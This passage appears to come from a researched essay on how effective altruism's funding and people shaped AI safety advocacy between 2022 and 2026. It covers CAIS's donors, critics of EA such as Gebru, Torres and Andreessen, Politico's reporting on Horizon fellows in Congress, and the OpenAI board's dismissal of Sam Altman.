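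CAIS itself relied largely on EA money. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, the month FTX failed. The same page lists another $4.0 million for general support in 2023, $1.4 million for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes, and $1.9 million in October 2023. These four grants total about $12.5 million, on top of the $6.5 million or more that CAIS had received from FTX.

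None of this money went to the signatories for signing, and it is hard to argue that Hinton or the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the sentence to please a small nonprofit's donors. The funding mattered more to the choice of question, because donors who thought extinction was the most important risk from AI paid for an organisation that agreed with them, and it asked experts about extinction. If somebody had funded an equally careful campaign about surveillance, many of the same professors might have signed that too. The statement is good evidence that many experts took the risk of extinction seriously, but weaker evidence that they would have ranked it first among AI's risks.

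CAIS and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, later separated, though it is unclear which of them initiated this. Open Philanthropy labelled its October 2023 payment an "exit grant", a term funders generally use for the last grant to an organisation they will stop supporting. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of US tax filings, shows $9.2 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and nothing in 2024, but it does show $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024. That was a small share of CAIS's income, but OpenAI's nonprofit is arguably a more awkward funder than Open Philanthropy for a group that warns about AI companies. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed a grant to CAIS from Tallinn alone, although Dustin Moskovitz joined him in funding several other groups in the same round.

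### "I do hope AI safety outgrows EA"

Hendrycks has explained his own view of EA most fully in reply to an accusation. In mid-2024 a post titled *Dan Hendrycks and EA* pointed out that he had gone through the 80,000 Hours programme and had taken $13 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX, yet told reporters he was not an effective altruist. (The total was probably nearer $19 million.)

In the EA Forum discussion, Hendrycks wrote that he had found the San Francisco Bay Area's EA community on AI risk intellectually dissatisfying since starting his doctorate at Berkeley. He said its members complained too much for what they contributed, deferred to one another, and had historically preferred armchair analysis of deep learning to experiments. He also disagreed with them about ethics. He was not a "strong axiological longtermist", roughly someone who thinks that which action has the best results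 depends mostly on its effects on the far future. He gave weight to special obligations, such as those to particular people, and to what people deserve. He had dealt with the Bay Area community because for a long time it was "the only game in town", and he hoped AI safety would outgrow EA.

Hendrycks has since gone further, taking a position that would be unusual for a spokesman of EA. The EA Forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* recommends an article in which he argues that utilitarian thinking at AI companies itself raises the risk of human extinction.

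Some effective altruists replied that he was judging the whole movement by one local group, and that many of them shared his complaints about it. One commenter guessed that established AI safety researchers no longer benefited from calling themselves effective altruists, so those with serious reservations had no reason to do so. Another noted that plenty of people who hate EA would take its money without hesitation.

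CAIS's director rejected important parts of EA's ethics and disliked its local culture, but he had built the organisation mostly with EA money. Musk's xAI made him its safety adviser in 2023, which gave him a role outside EA but also a possible conflict of interest. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid such conflicts, and that he still thought competition between AI companies was the largest risk factor.

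The person who had accused Hendrycks later pointed out in the thread that many scientists work on AI safety without any connection to EA, but they don't publish open letters or have billionaires to fund them, so the field looks more dominated by EA than it is. An independent scientist usually needs somebody else to write the letter, collect the signatures and contact newspapers. In 2023, the people with the staff and money to do this full-time had often got both from EA.

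### Protesters

PauseAI had much less staff and money. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in spring 2023 to demand an international pause in training the most powerful models. The group relied on volunteers and individual donors, some of them effective altruists, and held small demonstrations outside the offices of AI companies and governments. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, had previously been an EA organiser at Harvard.

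This history makes PauseAI a poor example of a group whose people were separate from effective altruism, since some of them had belonged to the movement, but its demands were more independent. Many effective altruists worked at the companies PauseAI picketed, or hoped to influence them from inside, and members of the EA Forum still describe the group as fringe.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, began work in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, came from Conjecture, an AI safety company whose head, Connor Leahy, had signed the FLI letter. Conjecture had raised its money from private investors instead of EA's grantmakers, but Bankman-Fried was one of those investors, so its funding was not cleanly separate from EA.

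### The British government

The British taskforce on advanced AI was the most financially separate from EA, since it spent public money for which ministers answered to Parliament. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. He had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race to "God-like AI".

The taskforce's advisers were less separate from effective altruism. Its board included Bengio and senior figures from intelligence and medicine, but also Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Its first outside partners included that centre's evaluation team and CAIS, both of which had taken FTX money. Hardly anyone else had experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities in 2023, so a government that wanted the tests done quickly would have found it hard to avoid these two groups.

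This could have biased the taskforce towards the risks its partners already studied. However, officials could ignore the advice, hire other people and read the test results, none of which a newspaper reader could do. Governments also tend to rely less on EA-funded experts once they have their own, and the taskforce became a permanent AI Safety Institute that November.

At the summit, on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. EA's influence in London might explain some of the agenda, but it is unlikely to explain why China signed. The countries also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, and Bengio became its chair.

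### Unprepared for attention

Some people in the field thought it had handled sudden public attention badly. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), someone who had read LessWrong for at least ten years asked why nobody had spent the previous decade or two training spokespeople, building relationships with politicians and preparing material for the public.

One answer was that the community had been tiny and made up mostly of computer scientists with no particular talent for talking to people. Before ChatGPT, the public cared far more about health care and the economy than about AI risk, and any media plan would have been out of date every couple of years. A volunteer who had organised introductory material on AI safety gave a less flattering answer. He wrote that the community had few doers compared to thinkers, and that the thinkers had sometimes actively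 discouraged broad outreach.

Hendrycks replied that he had prepared. At a rich person's party in 2022, before ChatGPT, he noticed that well-connected guests were becoming anxious about AI, and he cut back his technical work to write for wider audiences. He finished one paper for the general public months before GPT-4 came out and held it back until then.

Another commenter rejected the premise, arguing that newspapers had been sympathetic, CAIS had found credible signatories and the British government was spending millions, all just after the public relations disaster of FTX. The original poster doubted that FTX had been much of a setback, since hardly anyone in the polls would know that Bankman-Fried had supported work on AI risk. The commenter agreed about the public, but thought that the journalists and officials who dealt with AI did know. The commenter believed FTX had seriously damaged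 the "insider credibility" of the field's most powerful advocates, but that what remained was "enough to work with".

This is only one person's impression, but if it is right, it helps explain why Hinton and Bengio mattered so much, since their credibility had never come from the institutions that FTX damaged.

That summer, EA Forum users discussed how to treat such newcomers. One writer feared that members who had been laughed at for years would now act as gatekeepers, or carry on as though nothing had changed while governments turned to people like Hinton. The writer wanted members to befriend the newcomers, drop jargon such as "P(doom)", take criticism seriously and guide newcomers towards the largest risks. A reader thought "guide" overstated the role members would have, and that they would more often be one of several participants.

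Guiding newcomers also has a drawback that the discussion did not really address. A professor who learns what to worry about from EA's researchers, and then takes a grant from EA's donors, will be less useful as an independent voice. The community could reasonably explain its arguments to Bengio and answer his questions, but the more it steered people like him, the less their agreement would count as independent support.

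### Still too small a circle

Three years later, the complaint about outreach had returned in a stronger form. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, argues that AI safety has relied for too long on experts and private access to policymakers. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. The article concedes that the public can hardly tell AI safety from EA. In a 2024 survey, 17 prominent AI safety experts named insularity among the field's biggest mistakes.

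As a remedy, the article proposes a coalition with people who already have reasons to resent AI companies, such as parents, workers who fear for their jobs and people who live near data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and need allies with power of their own. Such spokespeople would be separate from EA in a way that even Bengio is not, because they would have come to the subject through their own lives.

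Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that such a movement would end up dropping existential risk. Campaigns for data centre bans and child safety laws can draw large crowds, but these measures do nothing about a system that escapes human control. He would rather protect the field's reputation for expertise. Both sides can cite a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, which found that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI. The result suggests that the issue needs allies to make progress, but also that those allies would give it up first in a compromise. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and will listen to whichever groups turn up.

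Leicht's worry about quality has some support. CAIS hired John Sherman, a Baltimore video producer who had become interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's TIME article, to lead its public engagement. They parted ways a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want the labs shut down.

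In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, citing the climate movement, which grew enormously with little violence against oil executives. That may well be right, but a group open to anyone can't choose its members as carefully as CAIS chose its signatories.

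## How did critics use the EA connection against AI risk claims in 2022 and 2023?

Critics were already using effective altruism to discredit warnings about AI before Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. Among these critics, AI ethics researchers wanted public attention and regulation to concentrate on the harm that existing systems do, for example through biased decisions. Investors and founders of AI companies mostly wanted less regulation, and journalists wanted to know who was paying the people who advised Congress on AI. Critics often mentioned Bankman-Fried, but his fraud was a fairly small part of their case. They objected mainly to EA's ideas and funding, and could have made most of the same points if FTX had been solvent.

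### Gebru's essay and the answer to the pause letter

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, helped lead Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Wired published her essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

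Gebru described EA as an "overwhelmingly white male group" with an alarming amount of influence. She wrote that EA was under scrutiny because of Bankman-Fried, but that its role in driving AI research had received less attention. She argued that EA had created a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She mainly cited funding as evidence. The donors who paid for AI safety research had also financed companies that built the largest models, and Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz had all invested in Anthropic.

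These payments were real, and Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but this funding doesn't show that EA caused the race. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by late 2023, more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. EA's donors may have mattered more in the early years, when fewer people would fund such work. Moskovitz later promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. That is a decent answer to a suspicion of greed but not to Gebru's complaint about results, because a donor with good motives can still speed up a race.

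Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Gebru had lost her job. Gebru and three co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their view that the letter contained some good recommendations, such as watermarks on AI-generated media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also called longtermism a dangerous ideology, a phrase that *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* repeated, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

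The pause letter had not relied on longtermism, but leaving out EA's premises did not stop critics from raising them. The four researchers criticized the publisher's outlook as much as the letter itself. Their own proposals did not depend on that criticism, and someone who feared extinction from AI could have supported all of them.

### TESCREAL

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper with Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists hope to enhance humans with technology, perhaps to the point of immortality. Extropians and cosmists also want to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect machines to overtake human intelligence.

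Torres set out the argument in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023. Torres argues that the seven movements share many members and a vision of the future in which superintelligent AI brings abundance and trillions of people live among the stars. In Torres's account, this vision motivates people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds human abilities in nearly every kind of mental work. Some of them come to fear AGI because it could kill everyone and prevent the utopia. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop building AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to build it faster, but Torres attributes both positions to the same worldview.

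Bankman-Fried has only a small part in the essay, as an example of earning to give.

As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper claims that transhumanism, and through it the whole bundle, descends from the eugenics movement, whose members wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The paper also lists billionaires who it says have supported the bundle or its vision, including Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Andreessen. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the paper's argument to contend that the humanity AI safety is meant to save leaves out Black people.

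Some of the critics' evidence reflects badly on the people involved, but it has little bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Nick Bostrom sent his racist email to the Extropians' mailing list. The Truthdig essay also cites a former effective altruist's report that EA leaders had tested a scheme for scoring members that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

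Gebru and Torres also made an argument that doesn't depend on this history. In the paper's abstract, most of which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test an undefined one like AGI. Many people in AI safety would agree.

The writer Ozy Brennan replied in detail in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will get very weird very soon. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Shared assumptions don't mean that everyone who holds one of the seven views holds the others, and Brennan thinks Torres often writes as though they do.

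Torres's definition of a "TESCREAList" has the same problem. It includes anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies, so an effective altruist who cares about future generations qualifies even if they don't want to live forever or settle Mars.

Torres also warned that longtermists might sacrifice people alive today for the sake of trillions who don't exist yet. Brennan answered that most people who worry about AI expect it soon, so their disagreement with Torres is about facts. Someone who thinks AI could kill us all within 30 years will worry about it with or without longtermism. On FTX, Brennan wrote that effective altruists had universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains people who do evil things. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Bankman-Fried had gone into finance as a result of EA's reasoning.

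### Did talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Both the essay and the acronym reflected a practical worry that legislators who spent time on extinction would have less time for bias, fraud or surveillance. Some researchers added that extinction was a worry for the privileged. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes their argument that elites fear the end of the world because AI is unlikely to harm them before it harms everyone else.

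In June 2024, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mostly on the AI safety side, examined the worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He had expected the two camps to be equally hostile, but found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethics. He also pointed out that the total amount of attention need not be fixed. Fear of extinction might make people take AI more seriously in general, and some of that interest could extend to present harms.

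He cites two early studies that support this. One found that attention to AI ethics and funding for it rose substantially between the open letters of spring 2023 and the end of that year. ChatGPT could explain much of the rise, since it gave people new reasons to care about both AI ethics and AI safety. The other was an experiment in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling AI ethics problems. Neither study settles the matter, but Häggström seems right that critics were too sure of the opposite.

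Häggström was harsher about the TESCREAL paper, which he called "grievance archaeology". Hinton had said he considered superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these were already happening and that people urgently needed to tackle them. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously cutting the 14 words that contained this addition. If Häggström is right about the cut, it made Hinton sound indifferent to problems he had called urgent, whatever the motive.

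Häggström nevertheless thought Torres had a point. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the statement on extinction risk and then carried on racing, and until recently people in AI safety had hardly dared to suggest slowing down. He also conceded that longtermist arguments, which he had used himself, were a needlessly roundabout way to warn people that AI might kill them within years.

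The weakest part of Häggström's essay is a section he admits is speculative. In it, he suggests that AI ethicists dismiss extinction risk partly because their politics lead them to see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. This explains opponents' beliefs by their ideology, much as the TESCREAL critique does. But his case doesn't depend on this speculation, because he first spends several pages arguing that the risk is real.

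### Andreessen, e/acc and Cohere

Marc Andreessen runs a venture capital firm with large investments in technology companies, including AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he described the belief in AI risk as a cult and named Bankman-Fried as one of the wealthy donors it had attracted "until recently". He also divided advocates of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States: those who sincerely believed that alcohol was evil, and those who wanted to make money by selling it illegally.

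Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October, attacked a much wider range of ideas. It listed existential risk as an enemy idea along with sustainability, social responsibility and tech ethics, so it attacked Gebru's field as much as Yudkowsky's. Its argument did not involve Bankman-Fried. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes its best-known claim, that deaths AI would have prevented if it had not been delayed are "a form of murder", and calls this a longtermist position. That seems wrong, since the deaths Andreessen had in mind, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, would mostly be those of people who are already alive.

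Andreessen was right that delaying AI could lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so even on the far too generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends on his belief that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, or that delay would do nothing to reduce it. His investments also gave him an interest in the question, so he was open to the same charge of self-interest that he made against the "bootleggers".

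Effective accelerationism (e/acc) was a loose online movement in favour of the fastest possible AI development, and its name parodied EA's. It began on Twitter in 2022, months before FTX failed. Its best-known voice was an anonymous account called Beff Jezos, which Forbes traced in December 2023 to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and founded a computing company. Members used "doomer" for anyone who feared AI and "decel" for anyone who wanted to slow it down, whether or not they had any connection with EA. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that the visions of the future held by EA and e/acc are "more or less identical".

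The leaders of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, criticised EA by name. VentureBeat recalled in January 2024 that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had reportedly written to staff about the movement's "self righteousness". His co-founder Nick Frosst said people should question a worldview that treats "the massive accumulation of personal wealth" as morally righteous. Frosst did not mention Bankman-Fried in the interview, but most readers would have noticed the resemblance.

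Frosst also said that EA hardly seemed to exist beyond AI, which was wrong, since EA was still spending hundreds of millions of dollars on global health. He did not think large language models threatened human survival, but accepted that true artificial general intelligence might arrive one day. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, another competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, told VentureBeat that EA mixed thoughtful attention to responsible use with "less grounded fear-mongering".

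### Who was paying for advice in Washington?

Politico published the most damaging reporting on EA's influence on 13 October 2023, while Bankman-Fried was on trial. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that he said Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies that build advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

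Bordelon introduced EA as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", but he based his case on a conflict of interest, not on FTX. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. The AI researcher Deborah Raji told Bordelon that if Congress required licences, only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would be able to get them.

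Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the rules would impose special costs on exactly those companies, while start-ups with less dangerous systems would avoid them. Both effects are possible, because a licence requirement that applied only to the largest models would spare a start-up at first but could later stop it from catching up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners", which makes it less likely that the fellows were part of a plan to help his company.

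Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations also pay for technology fellows in Congress. But Bordelon had found an August 2022 document stating that the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. According to the same document, the programme sought ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

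Four days after Bordelon's story, Fortune (2023) overstated the evidence when it wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Horizon listed many of the placements on its own website, where Bordelon had found them. His best evidence of secrecy concerned the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had written a licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He had asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, the document was not final.

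The report established that EA's main donor had bought a great deal of access, but not that the fellows had changed a bill. Senators' offices said that the senators made their own decisions, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing. People on both sides agreed that Congress relied on such fellows because it had too few experts of its own. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's principles on AI, feared that Congress would pay attention to AI only once and would focus on science fiction when it did. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted only "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", which Open Philanthropy could have supported with little harm to its aims.

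VentureBeat followed in December with a report on security. An Anthropic executive and two RAND researchers had warned that criminals or hostile states might steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. All three had close ties to EA. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also had long-standing ties to the movement and had served on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

The reporter then sought views from outside EA, and some of the answers were awkward for both sides. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, found neither EA nor e/acc "particularly helpful" for policy. Ian Bremmer, who runs a political risk firm, complained that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk looks trivial. But he thought it was a mistake to assume that people who wanted to protect model weights were acting purely out of business calculation. Mark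 Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said that officials had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into" Washington, and that those officials were not being duped. He added that his own company had taken no philanthropic money. This is probably the best reply to the claim that EA invented the government's concern, though he did not address how much EA's money had shaped that concern since.

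### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, fifteen days after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days.

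Four OpenAI directors had voted to remove Sam Altman. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining a Georgetown University research centre that it funded almost entirely. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the British half of Effective Ventures. VentureBeat reported that every director who was not an employee had EA connections, but Adam D'Angelo's was thin, since it consisted of sitting on the board of a software company that Dustin Moskovitz led. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist. He worried a lot about superintelligent AI but had not come to that concern through EA.

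Because the board gave so little explanation for removing Altman, other people supplied their own. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". On 22 November the Wall Street Journal claimed in a headline that EA had split Silicon Valley and fuelled the blowup at OpenAI. But Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed as interim chief executive, had already said publicly that it did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The theory was still a natural guess, because two directors had real ties to the movement, OpenAI was selling its products quickly, and EA was known for its fear of AI.

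Later evidence mostly supports Shear. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the new board had reasons to want the matter closed.

In a podcast that May, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

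Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. So the case against Altman came largely from two senior executives with no particular ties to EA, and it was mainly about honesty.

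Safety was relevant, since a board meant to keep a dangerous technology in check would naturally mind being misled about safety processes. Some of the directors' conduct also gave the EA theory a little support. The weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner reportedly answered that this could be consistent with its mission. That sounded fanatical to investors, but OpenAI's founding documents put its duty to humanity ahead of any duty to investors. A board without EA ties might have been more reluctant to take those documents literally, or might have handled the same complaints with better lawyers and a fuller public statement.

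Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, while D'Angelo kept his. Most people who read in November 2023 that EA had caused the upheaval at OpenAI had little reason to read a deposition two years later.

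## How far did organisations and people leave the EA label, and was it honest?

Between 2023 and 2026, AI safety gained more organisations of its own, and many people in the field stopped calling themselves effective altruists. But EA donors still dominated the field's funding, and staff still moved between the same few employers. Some people played down these connections when journalists asked, which started an argument within EA about honesty.

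### Student groups, conferences and Effective Ventures

The move away from the EA label was clearest at universities, where MacAskill found in 2025 that AI safety groups were often displacing EA ones. ChatGPT probably contributed more to this than the FTX collapse did.

Some local EA groups stayed together but took a more neutral name. Matt Reardon's *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a partly fictionalised retreat run by one of them. Only three or four of the roughly 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan, whereas Reardon would have expected about 70% before 2023. A short talk on earning to give mildly offended a few of them, and almost everything else was about AI. The numbers are only illustrative, but Reardon had been a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours and knew these groups well.

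Conferences changed less. CEA devoted its February 2024 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area to global catastrophic risks, much as Berger's working group had suggested, but returned to a general EA conference there the following year. CEA also kept its name, and by spring 2025 it was talking publicly about building up the EA brand.

Effective Ventures broke up largely because of the FTX collapse, which had shown the drawbacks of housing all its projects in the same two charities. Giving What We Can became a separate legal entity in 2024, and 80,000 Hours in 2025. The breakup mostly separated EA's organisations from one another. Giving What We Can, which had never been an AI safety organisation, remained as much a part of EA as before.

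### 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would devote its new work to helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI might arrive by 2030. It kept its older articles on other problems online, but readers who wanted new advice on global health careers would increasingly have to look elsewhere.

The FTX collapse explains little of this decision. 80,000 Hours made it more than two years after the bankruptcy, and had ranked AI among the most pressing problems long before then. The announcement also made the organisation more open about its priorities, as most of Berger's group had wanted.

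Reardon accepted that 80,000 Hours' change might be more honest, but it still made him uneasy. He saw comparing problems as the core of EA, and 80,000 Hours seemed to be announcing that it had finished comparing them. Someone gifted at animal advocacy might do more good in that field than in a mediocre AI career. The comparison could also be wrong, and an organisation that had stopped comparing problems would be slow to notice.

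Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main stated reason was that it now worked with many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024. The "co" in the new name stood for collaboration and "efficient" for its interest in doing more good per dollar. The new name is weak evidence of a retreat from EA, because the old one had not mentioned EA either and "efficient giving" nearly describes what EA set out to do. The organisation may have learned from the loss of the Future Fund that a field takes a risk by relying on one or two fortunes, but a funder could want more donors for other reasons.

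AI safety also became easier to learn about without EA's premises. BlueDot Impact runs a popular introductory course that grew out of the one the Cambridge student group began in 2021. According to Reardon, the course's most digestible reading on the risks of AI covered discrimination, copyright infringement, the exploitation of workers and several other harms before the ones he cared about. Readers can follow such a list without having a view on future generations.

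In a 2026 essay, Reardon argued that FTX's collapse had sped up two changes already under way. EA was becoming more professional, and its members increasingly agreed that AI mattered most. An AI safety organisation hiring an accountant has no reason to ask applicants about veganism or moral philosophy, so a plain, professional field was worth trying. After FTX, he wrote, the experiment became "the only lifeboat in a storm". His account seems about right, since Zabel had proposed a similar change before the bankruptcy.

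### The same money and people

Coefficient Giving remained the largest AI safety funder with roots in EA, and Moskovitz and Tuna remained by far its largest donors. It also kept funding EA's other causes. A reader of Reardon's essay pointed out that it had added $175 million to the $100 million it was already giving GiveWell for 2026. Another reader, who did not work on AI, replied that such totals were little comfort at an EA conference where hardly anyone could help them with their work.

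Staff also kept moving within the same circle. Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and led its research into questions such as how soon powerful AI might arrive. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Both moves were sensible for people who cared about AI and had unusually relevant experience. But they matter when interpreting any agreement about AI between Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, because some of the same people had shaped both organisations' thinking.

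The public faces of AI risk had already partly changed, since Hinton and Bengio were speaking from outside EA in 2023. Dario Amodei, one of the most prominent people to warn about AI after that, ran Anthropic, which had much closer ties to the movement. *NY Times feature on Anthropic*, an EA Forum post, quotes the newspaper's 2023 observation that some staff wore clothes from EA conferences to the office. The newspaper found so many social and professional ties between Anthropic and EA organisations that they were hard to track.

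Anthropic may also become the main source of new money. In April 2025, when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, an EA Forum commenter guessed that people sympathetic to EA held shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts its value at $1 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, and much of it goes to AI safety, the field will depend heavily on one company's share price. Reardon noticed the parallel with 2022, when people worried about a crypto bubble without suspecting fraud. The comparison has limits, because Anthropic sells a product that many people want, but donations could fall even without fraud.

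The newsletter writer Alex Shultz considered the new fortunes of Anthropic's employees bad news. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, divides these employees into open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and people who are at least curious about EA. It would be unfair to assume that anyone who declines the label belongs in the second group, though some employees had given critics a reason to suspect that they did.

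### Why people called themselves "EA-adjacent"

After November 2022, many people who had been happy to call themselves effective altruists began to say they were "EA-adjacent", meaning they shared EA's ideas or circles but declined the label. Matt Reardon's *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* (2025) offers an explanation, which he called incomplete speculation. In a few years, early members had seen a student philosophy club become a movement with more than $40 billion behind it, and then seen more than half of that money vanish in two or three days. Reardon thinks the shock led them to greatly overestimate how much outsiders blamed them, or thought about EA at all.

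Reardon also suspects that some of them hired communications advisers who told them to avoid offending anybody. Others seemed to privately define an effective altruist as an overconfident utilitarian who ignores every other view, and could therefore sincerely deny being one. But a journalist who asks about EA probably means the people who go to EA conferences and write on the EA Forum, so an answer based on a private definition will mislead.

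FTX must be part of the explanation, since by the end of 2023 many members had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Few Americans had heard of the movement, as Reardon says, but an AI company's executives mostly deal with people who are much more likely to know about it. Neel Nanda, the AI safety researcher who had wanted simpler introductions to EA, thought that many people in Silicon Valley's AI industry disliked EA because of Bankman-Fried and the dismissal of Sam Altman.

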